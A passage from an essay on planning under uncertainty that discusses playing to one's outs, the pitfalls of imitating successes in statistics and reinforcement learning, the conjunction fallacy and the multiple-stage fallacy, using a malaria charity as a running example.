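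Another commenter said that outs are hard to identify even in games slightly more complicated than Magic. If one out is that the next few turns go better than expected, a player usually does best to make ordinary good moves. The commenter added that if "playing to your outs" really means learning more about the position, the phrase is misleading and people should drop it.

Ladish agreed that outs are very hard to find, but did not think Yudkowsky's approach avoided the difficulty. He expected that in most worlds where humanity survives, some people will have found outs and played to them. He did not know of any himself, but he was working on things that outs might require and hoped somebody would come up with good outs.

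The two sides differ mainly over how much of the chance of success comes from unidentified outs. A planner might have a 2 percent chance of success through the one out she knows, while outs she hasn't thought of could provide another 8 percent. Committing everything to the known out gives her a 2 percent chance. Keeping money, allies and information in reserve might let her use half of the unknown outs when they appear, giving her a 4 percent chance. If the unknown outs added only 1 percent, she should commit. In poker that figure is zero because the player can count the pack, but in the real world nobody can measure it, and a long list of known outs does not show that it is small.

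The commenters have the stronger argument. Much of the advice's usefulness in cards comes from the player knowing the outs and only having to choose between them. Ladish gives that up when he tells people without outs to spend most of their time searching for them. His point about necessary steps still holds, because it does not depend on having a complete list of outs.

Commenters also worried about how readers would act on the slogan. One pointed out that a plan that does great damage is much easier to make than one that solves the problem, so the harm done by a few readers who convince themselves that a drastic act is the only out could outweigh the good done by many others. Ladish called this a legitimate concern, though he thought that people drawn to rash and destructive plans tend to carry them out badly. Another commenter pictured a hundred people playing to their outs without shared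 leadership, often working against each other, which is a problem a card player doesn't have because she alone plays her hand.

### Common among successes, or good at producing them?

So far the planner has assumed only that success is possible. In success-conditioned backchaining, the planner also looks at what the successes contain. This makes it easy to mistake P(action | success) for P(success | action), as in the restaurant example.

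Suppose people have tried to reach some goal 100 times. They used action A in 90 attempts and action B in 10.

| | Attempts | Successes | Success rate | Share of all successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 18 | 20% | 75% |
| B | 10 | 6 | 60% | 25% |
| Total | 100 | 24 | 24% | 100% |

B succeeds three times as often as A, but A accounts for three out of four successes, only because far more people tried it. Someone who interviewed the successful people would hear mostly about A.

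If the next hundred people copy the mix they see among the successes, 75 will use A and 25 will use B. On average, 15 will succeed with each, for a success rate of 30 percent. This is better than 24 percent, so imitating success helps a little. But if all of them used B, and B worked as well for everyone as it did for the first ten, 60 percent would succeed.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for turning a conditional probability round, shows what went wrong:

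P(action | success) = P(action) × P(success | action) / P(success)

An action's share of the successes is its share of all attempts multiplied by the ratio of its success rate to the average. For A this is 90 percent × (20/24) = 75 percent, and for B it is 10 percent × (60/24) = 25 percent. A's share falls from 90 percent of attempts to 75 percent of successes, while B's rises from 10 percent to 25 percent. These changes show that B has the higher success rate, but someone who sees only the successes cannot see the changes.

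People can learn something from successes alone if they know how common each action is in general. Lifchits, Anderson and colleagues prove in *Success stories cause false beliefs about success* (2021) that if a feature is more common among successes than in the whole population, success is more probable with the feature than without it. This requires a representative sample of successes and an accurate figure for the population, and popular books about success seldom provide either. Even with both, the result is only a correlation, since the people who took an action may also have had more money or experience.

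Another problem arises when authors choose their own examples, because they can usually find a few successes that share any given feature. Lifchits and colleagues illustrate this with a diagram of successes and failures, some marked with a rectangle. Four of the five successes in a hand-picked group have rectangles, but only 6 of all 17 successes do, and in the whole population rectangles are associated with failure. Someone inventing a success story has even more freedom than an author choosing real ones, because they can include whatever they already believe matters.

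To test whether such examples influence decisions, Lifchits and colleagues asked people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk to bet on whether a company founded by a college graduate or one founded by a college dropout was more likely to become a "unicorn", a start-up worth more than a billion dollars. One group first saw five unicorns with founders who had graduated, another saw five with founders who had dropped out, and a third saw no examples. Both lists contained the same five companies, each of which had both graduates and dropouts among its founders, so the researchers could name a graduate for one group and a dropout for the other. Spotify, for instance, has one of each.

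Participants also read that there were plenty of examples on the other side, and they had to acknowledge that their own examples were biased. Those who had seen dropouts were still 55 percentage points more likely to bet on the dropout than those who had seen graduates. Most reported medium or high confidence, and many explained why dropping out, or graduating, leads to success. The examples contained no such explanations, so the participants had made them up. Warning people that a success story is only one possibility may therefore not help much, although these participants had little to lose, since they earned 50 cents for taking part and could win a dollar.

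### Luck in the record

Luck makes successes still more misleading. If 100 cautious companies each earn 50, and half of 100 daring companies earn 100 while the other half earn nothing and close, both strategies earn 50 on average. But someone who looks only at the survivors sees daring companies earning 100 and cautious ones earning 50, and concludes that the daring strategy is more profitable.

Jerker Denrell's *Vicarious Learning, Undersampling of Failure, and the Myths of Management* (2003) shows that risky practices unrelated to performance across all organisations, such as concentrating resources instead of spreading them, can seem to improve it among the survivors. Planners who work from a single success story and look to history for evidence that betting everything on one path works will therefore mostly find the bets that paid off.

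When Denrell asked some experts on "best practices" whether they had studied failures as well as successes, they answered, "we haven't looked at failures, but that's because we're interested in success" (Stanford Graduate School of Business, 2004). Later work by Denrell and Liu shows that even the best performers may not be the most skilled. When early success makes further success easier, an extreme result is more a sign of that process than of unusual ability.

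### Machines that imitate success

Computer scientists have studied the same reasoning in a form precise enough for proofs. In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns to choose actions that earn a high score. Some methods train the agent to predict which action people or programs took in each situation, given their final score. The user then specifies a high score, and the agent takes the actions it predicts. *Decision Transformer*, introduced in 2021, is the best-known example. This is much like a consultant's client supposing that the goal was reached and filling in what must have come before.

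Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, showed that such agents mistake luck for skill when chance affects the score. Their simplest example is a game with three actions, which the training data contain equally often. One always earns 1 point. The other two are gambles that lose points on average, but one of them earns exactly 1 point half the time. Among the attempts that earned 1 point, two-thirds therefore used the safe action and one-third used the gamble. An agent that aims for 1 point copies this mix. The gamble's average is −2.5, so the agent's average is

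(2/3 × 1) + (1/3 × −2.5) = −0.17

This is better than choosing at random, but the agent could have earned 1 point every time. More data would not help, because the agent has already learned the mix correctly and the mix is the wrong thing to copy.

Paster and colleagues found the same weakness in harder games. In their version of 2048, a puzzle in which players combine numbered tiles and new tiles appear at random, agents trained on final scores won about 60 percent of the time at best, and did equally well with 5 percent of the data as with all 5 million steps. An agent trained by the researchers' own method won about 80 percent of the time. In Connect Four, the opponent had a 20 percent chance of never playing in the rightmost column, and some of the training data came from a player who always dropped its pieces there. That strategy works only when the opponent avoids the column. The score-trained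 agents' best average result was 0.8 according to the paper's table and 0.2 according to its text, both below the 0.99 that the researchers' method achieved.

Their method groups attempts by what the agent did, regardless of how chance turned out, and labels each attempt with its group's average score. In the gambling game, all attempts with the same gamble get the label −2.5, whether they won or lost. The agent then aims for a high average and picks the safe action instead of copying the gambles that happened to win.

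Paster and colleagues also proved when the simple approach is reliable. Knowing that somebody reached the goal must give no information about how chance turned out along the way. This is always true if chance plays no part, as in a maze, and anyone who repeats a successful sequence of moves will succeed again. But a successful malaria campaign may have benefited from a dry year that kept the mosquitoes down, and nobody can repeat that by following the plan.

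*Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (Russo, 2026) analyses "success conditioning", which means choosing each action as often as it appears among the successes. If success is defined as exactly what one wants, copying this mix exactly never lowers the success rate. For a single decision, the proportional gain equals the square of the coefficient of variation of the actions' success rates (their standard deviation divided by their mean, with each action weighted by how often people tried it). In the example with A and B, the mean is 24 percent and the standard deviation is 12 percent. The coefficient is therefore 0.5 and its square is 0.25, so the success rate rises by a quarter, from 24 to 30 percent.

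Copying successes gains almost nothing when actions differ little in how well they work. Russo describes two options that succeed 49.5 and 50.5 percent of the time and that people have tried equally often. Copying the successes raises the success rate from 50 to 50.005 percent, one-hundredth of the improvement available. The method is safe because it changes behavior only slightly. It shifts especially little toward actions that people rarely tried, which is why B got only a quarter of the attempts in the earlier example.

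The guarantee does not hold when the target differs from the real aim, for example a very high score instead of a good average. Russo shows this with 100 options. One reliably scores around 0.9. The other 99 average 0.5, but their scores are erratic and often close to 0 or 1. If success means beating a fairly high score, imitation favours the reliable option and works better than usual. If success means beating an extremely high score, the reliable option hardly ever succeeds and the erratic ones sometimes do, so imitation moves toward them and the average falls. By the same logic, someone who imagines a spectacular success instead of an adequate one is likely to fill the story with long shots.

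*Imitating Past Successes can be Very Suboptimal* (Eysenbach, Udatha and colleagues, 2022) had shown earlier that imitation can also do harm when people combine successes at different goals. The paper examined methods that count every attempt as a success at whatever it achieved. Imagine a robot on slippery ground that reaches the left door 60 percent of the time and the right door 40 percent when it turns left, and the reverse when it turns right. It already turns the correct way nine times out of ten, so it reaches the door it wants 58 percent of the time. Somebody then pools all its attempts, half of them aimed at each door, and trains it to reach the left door by copying those that ended there. Only 60 percent of these began with a left turn, so the robot now turns left only 60 percent of the time, and its success rate drops to 52 percent.

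In Eysenbach and colleagues' example, the result is about 13 percent worse, and they prove that repeating the procedure can make it worse each time. This happens because the procedure averages over goals that call for different actions in the same situation. A charity would run the same risk if it looked for what successful health campaigns have in common, regardless of which disease they were fighting.

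An obvious remedy is to look at failures as well. In the example with A and B, A accounts for 72 of the 76 failures, or 95 percent, but only 75 percent of the successes, so A is the worse choice. *Learning from Failures* (Sarangi and Sinha, 2026) studies methods that train a program to make successful actions more likely than failed ones by some margin, while still imitating the successes. For single decisions, Sarangi and Sinha prove that this does at least as well as imitation alone if the margin and the weight on imitation are large enough. With a small margin it can do worse. One version, which ignores how often people took each action, can even do worse than no training. Most plans involve sequences of decisions, and for these Sarangi and Sinha construct a case in which plain imitation of successes beats both of their methods at every setting.

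Repetition is another remedy. Brun and Sun (2026), in *On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization*, prove that if people keep copying the latest successes, acting on them and recording what happens, they approach the best result possible with the actions they started with. In the example with A and B, the success rate would rise from 24 percent to 30, 40, 50 and 56 percent, approaching 60. But each step needs a new round of real attempts, and the malaria charity has one district and ten years. Its staff would gain no evidence by imagining the vaccine succeeding five times. Copying also never introduces an action that was missing from the first round.

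## Why does a detailed success story seem likelier than it is?

Imagining the vaccine succeeding would probably make the charity's staff more confident that it will, even without new evidence. People tend to judge an outcome more likely after they have pictured it or heard how it could happen, even when each added detail makes the account less probable. Multiplying the chances of the steps exposes this error, but doing so carelessly makes success seem less likely than it is.

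### Four likely steps

Suppose the staff estimate each step of the vaccine story, assuming each time that the earlier steps have worked. They give a 70 percent chance that developers produce a vaccine that stops transmission, 70 percent that the government approves it and donors pay, 60 percent that health teams reach nearly everyone, and 70 percent that protection lasts long enough. Every step is more likely than not, so someone reading the story would find nothing to object to. But the chance of the whole story is

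0.7 × 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.21

or about one in five.

A plan can also be unlikely to succeed even when each step is likely to. If a plan depends on seven independent steps, each with a 90 percent chance of success, all seven will succeed only 48 percent of the time. Yudkowsky (2006), in *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgment of global risks*, notes that people overestimate the chance that seven such events will all happen. They also underestimate the chance that at least one of seven events will happen when each has a probability of 10 percent. For a planner these are the same mistake, because if each of the seven steps has a 10 percent chance of failing, at least one will fail 52 percent of the time.

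### Adding a cause

Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, found that people often raise their estimate of a story's probability as the story gets longer. A mere failure to multiply the probabilities of its parts would not explain this, because it would only lead people to lower their estimates too little.

Their best-known problem describes Linda, a bright, outspoken single woman of 31 who studied philosophy, cared about discrimination and went on anti-nuclear demonstrations. They asked 142 students whether it was more probable that Linda is a bank teller or that she is a bank teller and an active feminist. The second answer cannot be right, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, but 85 percent chose it. Judging a conjunction to be more probable than one of its parts is called the *conjunction fallacy*.

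Tversky and Kahneman then tried to eliminate the fallacy. They changed the first option so that Linda was a bank teller "whether or not" she was a feminist, and 57 percent of a new group still rated the feminist bank teller as more likely. When they asked which statement people would bet on to win $10, 56 percent picked the feminist bank teller. Even among graduate students who had taken several statistics courses, 36 percent made the mistake. But when they left out the character sketch and described Linda only as a 31-year-old woman, almost everyone got the order right. This suggests that people can apply the rule but stop applying it when a detail fits what they imagine.

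The study that matters most for planners took place in July 1982, when Tversky and Kahneman gave questions to 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. Most were analysts working for companies, universities or research institutes, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the probability of a Soviet invasion of Poland and a complete suspension of US-Soviet relations, both in 1983.

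Forecasters who judged the invasion and suspension together, the more demanding event, gave an average estimate of 0.47 percent, more than three times the 0.14 percent from those who judged the suspension alone. These averages are geometric means, which limit the effect of a few high answers. A similar question about oil gave a smaller difference. The average estimate was 0.22 percent for a 30 percent fall in American oil consumption and 0.36 percent for the same fall together with a dramatic rise in prices.

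The threefold ratio sounds more dramatic than it was. The forecasters answered by choosing one of nine categories, and the gap between 0.14 and 0.47 is a little less than the distance from the category for 0.1 percent to the next one up, 0.5 percent. In absolute terms it is a third of a percentage point. Still, the estimates moved in the wrong direction, and they moved among people who made forecasts for a living. (Philip Tetlock later found that scenario exercises can inflate experts' probabilities too.)

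Tversky and Kahneman think this happens because people find it easier to judge how likely an effect is given its cause than how likely both are together. If Soviet troops entered Poland, a break in relations would seem quite likely, and that impression raises the estimate for the whole scenario. The same thing can happen with the vaccine story. A doctor asked whether health teams could deliver an approved and funded vaccine might sensibly answer "probably". That one likely step then makes the whole story seem likely, although nobody has approved or funded the vaccine.

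Some causes make a story seem likelier than others do. In another problem, students read about Mr. P., a mild-mannered importer with a smuggling conviction who was now under police investigation, and ranked several possibilities about him by likelihood. For half of them, one possibility was that he had killed one of his employees. For the rest, it was that he had killed one "to prevent him from talking to the police". In the first group, 23 percent thought the killing more likely than that Mr. P. was a drug addict, compared with 50 percent in the second. Tversky and Kahneman found that a motive tends to have this effect when it explains the event well, is fairly likely in itself and doesn't come to mind unprompted. The steps that a good strategy consultant adds to a success story have the same three properties.

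### Imagining that it happened

Inventing a story can also make it seem likelier to the person who invented it. For *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event* (1978), Carroll asked 97 students before the 1976 American presidential election to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined a Carter victory rated his chances higher than those who imagined a Ford victory did.

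In a second experiment, 93 students imagined a good or a bad season for the college football team that had won the previous championship. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict an invitation to a major end-of-season game, but they did not predict a better win-loss record. In both experiments, Carroll also asked some students to explain the outcome they imagined, but explaining it had no effect beyond that of imagining it. He concluded that an event seems more likely when it comes to mind more easily, whether or not people have worked out what would cause it.

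The effect extends to people's own lives. In 1982, Gregory, Cialdini and Carpenter reported that people who imagined winning a contest, or being arrested for a crime, came to believe more strongly that it could happen to them. Householders who imagined enjoying cable television were also later more likely to subscribe than those who had only read about its benefits.

Derek Koehler reviewed these experiments in *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment* (1991). He argued that people given such a task temporarily assume the hypothesis is true and ask how well it accounts for what they know. This assumption changes what information they look for and how they interpret the evidence, and it makes the alternatives seem less likely. Some of these effects persist after they drop the assumption. On Koehler's account, any task that requires people to treat a hypothesis as true raises their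 confidence in it.

This applies closely to success-conditioned backchaining. The bridge declarer is supposed to drop her assumption about the king of spades once she has chosen a card, but Koehler's review suggests that people find this hard. A workshop sets the kind of task he describes when it tells participants to suppose that it is four years from now and the goal has been reached, then asks them how it happened. They may leave with a better plan, but they will be more confident whether or not the plan improved.

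Several research groups reported this effect in the late 1970s and early 1980s, and Tešić and Hahn describe the evidence that explanations increase confidence as consistent. But nobody seems to have published a preregistered replication of Carroll's own experiments, and his football result shows that the effect can appear on one measure and be absent from a closely related one. Garcia Jimenez, Mazzoni and D'Argembeau (2023) report that people believe more strongly in future events that they imagine vividly and easily. That alone doesn't show that imagining an event strengthens belief in it, because likely events may be easier to picture. They also report that belief depends on how well an event fits what people know about their own lives, which limits the influence of imagination. The direction of the effect is fairly secure, but its size in a real planning meeting is unknown.

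### Unpacking one side

*Support theory*, which Tversky and Koehler published in 1994, offers a more general account. It holds that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, so two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. Each description has a certain amount of support, s, meaning roughly the strength of the evidence that it brings to mind. When people judge whether A or B is true, the probability they give to A is

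s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

An event usually seems likelier when its description lists the possibilities it covers, a practice psychologists call *unpacking*. "She will travel by bus, train, car or some other way" brings more to mind than "she will travel", although both cover the same cases.

Suppose the charity's staff give "malaria ends here" and "malaria persists here" 4 units of support each, so they judge the chance of success to be 50 percent. Then somebody describes success as coming through a vaccine, mass medication, better nets or some other means. If this raises the support for success to 6, the staff will judge its chance to be 60 percent. If somebody had instead listed the ways malaria might persist, and this had raised the support for persistence to 6, they would have judged the chance of success to be 40 percent, even though the facts about malaria were the same.

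Planners who write success stories do something close to this. They describe success at length and leave failure as a single word, so only success gains support. The theory doesn't fit exactly, because unpacking lists alternatives joined by "or", which leaves the true probability unchanged, whereas the steps of a story are joined by "and", which lowers it. But narrowing an event to one vivid version has a similar effect. Yudkowsky describes a study in which business students about to travel to Bangkok said what they would pay for terrorism insurance. The average was highest, at $17.19, in the group offered the least cover, which was for the flight home from Thailand. It was $13.90 for the flights in both directions and $7.44 for the entire trip.

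Tversky and Kahneman noted in 1983 that a plan's success makes a better story than its failure. A plan succeeds through a sequence of likely steps, but it can fail in many ways, each of them unlikely and none a convincing story on its own. People who judge probability by stories will therefore rate a careful plan as more likely to succeed than to fail, even when the two are equally probable.

### Did people misread the question?

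Gerd Gigerenzer and Ralph Hertwig doubted that people were making an error. *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias* (Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues, 2021) summarises their objection that participants did not understand "probability" and "and" as the experimenters did. In ordinary English, a probable story can be one that makes sense. "And" can also combine two groups, as in "the shop sells boots and sandals", so "bank tellers and feminists" could mean bank tellers plus feminists. Someone who read the question either way could rank the longer description higher without breaking any rule of probability.

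One piece of evidence for this view comes from Tversky and Kahneman themselves. They asked students what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one. The second figure cannot be larger than the first, but 65 percent of the students gave a larger one. When the researchers asked instead how many of 100 surveyed men fell into each group, only 25 percent made the mistake. That rate dropped to 11 percent when they also asked how many of the men were over 55.

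Both sides agreed that counting helps but disagreed about why. Tversky and Kahneman thought that people who picture a hundred individuals can see that one group is part of the other. Hertwig and Gigerenzer thought that "how many" has fewer meanings than "how probable", so the misunderstanding disappears.

Hertwig and Kahneman then tested their disagreement together, with Barbara Mellers as arbiter, in what they called an adversarial collaboration (Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman, 2001, *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?*). They asked participants how many of 100 people like Linda fitted a description, and gave different participants different descriptions. Hertwig predicted that the effect would vanish if they replaced "bank tellers and feminists" with "bank tellers and are feminists", which can only mean people who are both. Kahneman predicted that it would survive.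 Chandrashekar and colleagues repeated the test twenty years later in a preregistered study of 1,032 people on Mechanical Turk.

| Average answer, out of 100 people like Linda | Bank tellers | Bank tellers and feminists | Bank tellers and are feminists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mellers and colleagues, experiment 1 | 24.6 | 39.9 | 40.2 |
| Mellers and colleagues, experiment 2 | 21.4 | 30.4 | 21.8 |
| Mellers and colleagues, experiment 3 | 14.3 | 26.4 | 22.8 |
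| Chandrashekar and colleagues | 9.9 | 18.8 | 19.6 |

The second experiment supported Hertwig's position, and the other two supported Kahneman's. In the much larger replication, people thought there were about twice as many feminist bank tellers as bank tellers, and the clearer wording did not reduce this error.

The results for a second character, James, weaken the case for Kahneman. Participants also read about James, a rebellious college dropout from a family of artists, and estimated how many people like him were Republicans, or Republicans and artists. In the original experiments, the clearer wording produced the effect for James in only one of three attempts. In the replication, neither wording produced it: people gave an average of 18 for Republicans and about 15 for Republicans who were artists, which is the logical order. Chandrashekar and colleagues suggest that the effect depends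 on context. Nobody has a good explanation for why Linda produces it so reliably and James does not.

Tentori, Bonini and Osherson (2004) checked more directly how each participant understood "and". Most understood it correctly, and most of those still committed the fallacy.

The objection about wording is even weaker against the scenario experiments. The forecasters in Istanbul answered in percentages, so they were unlikely to read "probable" as "sensible". As Yudkowsky points out in *Conjunction Fallacy*, each of them saw only one version, so nobody could have taken the bare suspension to mean a suspension without an invasion. The "and" between the invasion and the suspension is still open to dispute, but Tversky and Kahneman also asked 245 students about disasters in 1983, and there the longer version contained no such "and". Students who estimated the chance of a flood somewhere in North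 America that would drown more than 1,000 people gave an average of 2.2 percent. Those who estimated the chance of a Californian earthquake *causing* such a flood gave an average of 3.1 percent.

### What planners should take from this

People do not always prefer the longer story, contrary to the textbook version. Tversky and Kahneman wrote that they had designed their problems to elicit errors and that the error rates did not show how common such errors are elsewhere. James shows that an added detail can fail to make a story seem likelier even in a problem designed to produce that effect. Franiatte, Boissin and colleagues also note that a short, plain-language explanation can improve people's reasoning on puzzles like these.

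Success stories, however, resemble the problems in which people often make the error. Their writers choose steps that fit together and leave out any that don't. Planners also rarely see the longer and shorter versions side by side. The charity's board will read "the vaccine programme ends malaria here by way of these four steps", but it won't see the shorter claim "malaria ends here" on its own. The Istanbul forecasters were in the same position, so they had no chance to notice that their answers clashed with the other group's.

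People also have a good reason to like detail. Tversky and Kahneman point out that a useful forecast trades some probability for information. "Inflation will be between 6 and 9 percent" can be more useful than "between 3 and 12 percent", even though the narrower range is more likely to be wrong. In the same way, a board that wants to know what to buy should prefer the four-step story to a vague hope. The mistake is to let that preference affect the estimate of how likely the story is. Tversky and Kahneman thought scenarios were good for stimulating the imagination and showing that an outcome is feasible, but they warned against using them as the main way to assess probabilities.

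### The multiple-stage fallacy

The obvious way to correct for this is to break the story into steps and multiply their probabilities. In August 2015, the statistician Nate Silver did this to estimate Donald Trump's chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. He listed six stages and gave Trump a 50 percent chance of getting through each. Multiplied together, these come to 1.6 percent, which Silver rounded to 2.

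Trump won the nomination, and Silver later conceded that "we basically got the Republican race wrong" (Business Insider, *NATE SILVER*). One surprise doesn't discredit a forecast, since things with a 2 percent chance sometimes happen. The forecast's midway figures are more telling. After Trump had passed four stages, they implied a 25 percent chance that he would pass the other two, while prediction markets, where people bet on such outcomes, put it at 74 percent.

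Yudkowsky used the name *multiple-stage fallacy* for listing the stages on the way to an outcome, giving each a probability, and multiplying them to get an answer that is much too small. He thought people went wrong mainly by estimating each stage's probability as it looks today, rather than its probability given that all the earlier stages went well.

The vaccine story shows how much this matters. Imagine that half of all the worlds the charity might be in are favourable. The health ministry is competent, the public trusts it and donors are generous, so each of the four steps has a 95 percent chance. In the other half, all of this is missing and each step has a 40 percent chance. The staff don't know which kind of world they are in. Asked about any step on its own, they should answer 67.5 percent, the average of the two. Multiplying four of those gives

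0.675 × 0.675 × 0.675 × 0.675 = 0.21

The true chance is the average of what happens in the two kinds of world:

½ × 0.95⁴ + ½ × 0.40⁴ = 0.41 + 0.01 = 0.42

Multiplying the steps' probabilities as if they were independent gives half the correct answer, because the steps tend to succeed or fail together. If the first step works, that is evidence that conditions are favourable, so the staff should think the second is more likely to work too.

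| Step | Chance that the world is favourable, given that all earlier steps worked | Chance of this step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 67.5% |
| 2 | 70% | 79% |
| 3 | 85% | 87% |
| 4 | 93% | 91% |

Multiplying the last column gives 0.42, as it should. The staff were right to multiply, since the multiplication rule is a theorem, but wrong to put 67.5 percent in every row.

Multiplying the separate probabilities of each step can also overstate a plan's chance of success when the steps depend on each other. Suppose the vaccine is equally likely to be strong and expensive or weak and cheap. The strong one has a 95 percent chance of giving lasting protection and a 40 percent chance of reaching everyone, while the weak one has a 40 percent chance of giving lasting protection and a 95 percent chance of reaching everyone. Each step averages 67.5 percent, and the product of the averages is 0.46. But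 the true chance of success is 0.95 × 0.40 = 0.38 for either vaccine. Correlation between two steps raises the chance that both succeed only if success at one makes success at the other more likely.

Yudkowsky also complains that people avoid extreme probabilities, especially if they have read about overconfidence. The staff put approval and funding at 70 percent. A sceptic could divide that step into seven smaller ones, such as filing the application, passing the safety review and signing the first donor. For the total to stay at 70 percent, each must have a chance of about 95 percent. If the sceptic gives each a modest-sounding 80 percent, the total falls to 21 percent. Someone could make a plan look hopeless by continuing to divide its steps this way. People also treat a stage as necessary when events could have bypassed it, which again makes the product too low.

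In support theory's terms, a sceptic who lists many hurdles is unpacking failure, just as an enthusiast who tells a detailed story is unpacking success, and both believe they are being thorough.

### When to multiply

Yudkowsky goes too far in advising against this style of reasoning altogether. His worst example was the blogger Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics would work, meaning that future technology could revive people frozen after death. In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), Kaufman replied that each of his probabilities had assumed success at the earlier stages, and that he had looked for alternative routes and found none that added much. He admitted that his first version had so many categories of "other" failure that together they came to 75 percent, which he corrected in a later version.

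Kaufman also conceded that it is very hard to imagine having seen several unlikely things happen and to fully believe it. A commenter under the repost of Yudkowsky's piece gave the example of cryonics. If a long series of steps went well, the likeliest explanation might be that cryonics had become big and successful, which would make most of the later steps easier too. Someone estimating some thirty items has to think of such explanations and adjust every later figure for them. *Multiple stages of fallacy* (2023), which discusses estimates of the chance that AI systems seize power, argues that the method gives answers that are systematically too low.

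Kaufman's best argument is that businesses routinely multiply the rates for successive stages, and it works. Suppose 1,000 people visit an online shop, 100 put something in their basket, 60 of those start to pay and 50 finish. The rates are 10, 60 and 83 percent, and their product is 5 percent, the share of visitors who bought something. The shop's owner counts the customers who reach each stage rather than imagining what they are like, so each rate already takes the earlier stages into account.

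Multiplication is therefore most reliable when there are records of what happened after each stage. The charity could look up how often approved vaccines later reached nearly everyone in districts like its own, and use that rate for step 3. It has no such record for a vaccine that nobody has developed yet, so the staff have to imagine the earlier success in some detail (who paid, what the trials showed, how the public reacted) before they estimate the probability of the next step.

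Multiplying even rough probabilities for each step is useful when people have accepted a story because each step sounded likely. A board that felt 60 or 70 percent sure of the vaccine story will learn something from seeing that the product is 0.21. It should give much less weight to a product of a dozen guesses, particularly if the person who listed the steps already disliked the plan.

Whether the charity should use 0.21 or 0.42 depends on what its staff asked. If they took the steps in order, each time supposing that the earlier ones had succeeded, 0.21 is right. If they asked four specialists to judge one step each, without hearing about the others, the figures are averages over good and bad worlds, and the real chance could be twice as high. The figures would look the same either way. Both answers cover only the vaccine and leave out the other six paths.

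## What does a plan built on one path leave out?

A plan built on one path leaves out the effects its actions would have if success came another way. An action that helps somewhat on every path can therefore be the best choice overall, even if it isn't the best for any single path. People rarely correct for this because they give too little weight to possibilities that nobody has named. Planners sometimes have good reasons to concentrate their efforts, but most of these are reasons to finish one project, which can still serve many paths.

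### Adding up over the paths

Suppose a goal has several paths and no two of them can both happen. Let pᵢ be the probability that success comes by path i if the planner does nothing, and let rᵢ(a) be the proportion by which action a raises that probability. The action then adds

V(a) = Σ pᵢ × rᵢ(a)

to the chance of success, where the sum covers every path. If a path has a probability of 0.30 and the action raises it by a tenth, that path contributes 0.03. A planner who works from one story calculates one term of the sum and leaves out the others.

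The charity's vaccine path has a probability of 0.21, the product of the probabilities of its four steps. Suppose each of the other six paths has a probability of 0.05, for a total of 0.30. The paths don't overlap because the staff credit each possible success to the one path that contributed most to it.

Suppose also that A (cold storage, vaccinators and records) makes the vaccine path a fifth more likely and does not affect the others, while B (health workers and surveillance) makes every path 15 percent more likely. B helps the vaccine path too, because workers who trace the remaining cases can tell the vaccinators which villages they missed.

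| Added to the chance of success | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| On the vaccine path | 0.041 | 0.031 |
| On the six other paths | 0 | 0.045 |
| In total | 0.041 | 0.076 |

(Before rounding, the vaccine path's probability is 0.2058, so a fifth of it is 0.041 and not 0.042.)

A is the better choice in the vaccine story, so staff who choose it have worked that story out correctly. But B adds nearly twice as much as A across all seven paths.

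Holding more workshops would not necessarily reveal this. Suppose the charity runs seven, one for each path, and each path has a specialist project that raises that path's probability by a fifth. The workshop on draining breeding sites recommends diggers, the one on insecticides recommends spray teams, and so on. On each of the six smaller paths the specialist project adds 0.010 and B adds 0.0075, so B comes second in all seven workshops and none of them recommends it. B is still worth more than any project they do recommend, but somebody has to add up its value across the workshops to find that out.

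The result doesn't depend much on the simplifications. If the paths were independent and several could happen together, the charity's chance of success would be 0.42 instead of 0.51, and A would add 0.030 and B would add 0.049. If B did nothing for the vaccine path, it would still add 0.045 through the others, slightly more than A.

### Two errors that combine

A adds 0.20 times the vaccine path's probability, and B adds 0.15 times the combined probability of all the paths. A is better only if the other paths' combined probability is less than a third of the vaccine path's, or about 0.07. A sceptic would have to cut the other paths' combined probability by more than three-quarters to make A the better choice. Even if good conditions help every step of the vaccine story at once and its true probability is 0.42, the break-even point is only 0.14.

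The staff may not see it this way after their workshop. Suppose they now give the story a probability of 0.5 and all the other paths combined a probability of 0.05.

| What the staff believe | Vaccine path | Other paths | A seems to add | B seems to add |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The true figures | 0.21 | 0.30 | 0.041 | 0.076 |
| Story overrated | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| Other paths neglected | 0.21 | 0.05 | 0.041 | 0.038 |
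| Both errors | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.083 |

Neglecting the other paths is the more harmful error, since it is enough on its own to put A narrowly ahead. Overrating the story isn't, but it makes the neglect harder to recover from by raising the break-even point from 0.07 to 0.17. A colleague might point out some of the missing paths, leading the staff to raise their figure for the rest to 0.15. They would then switch to B if they had the vaccine path right, but stay with A if they still thought that path had an even chance. In the latter case, they would also value A at more than twice its real worth, and might pay too much for it.

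### Fault trees and the missing branches

Experiments on a similar task suggest it is fair to assume that the staff would put six real possibilities at 0.05 in total.

Engineers use a *fault tree*, a branching diagram of the ways a system can fail, to estimate how likely a failure is. In 1978, Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein tested what happens when the diagram is incomplete, a study they described again in *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980). Students looked at a fault tree for a car that won't start and estimated how many of every 100 such failures came from each cause. The full tree had branches for the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition system, other engine problems and mischief, plus one for "all other problems". Other students saw a tree with three of the named branches removed.

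A person who notices the gap should move the missing branches' share to "all other problems". The full-tree group attributed 39 percent of failures to starting, ignition and mischief and 8 percent to "other", so the group that couldn't see those three branches should have given "other" 47 percent. They gave it 14 percent. Most of the missing probability went to the branches still on the page, with the battery's share rising from 26 percent to 43 percent.

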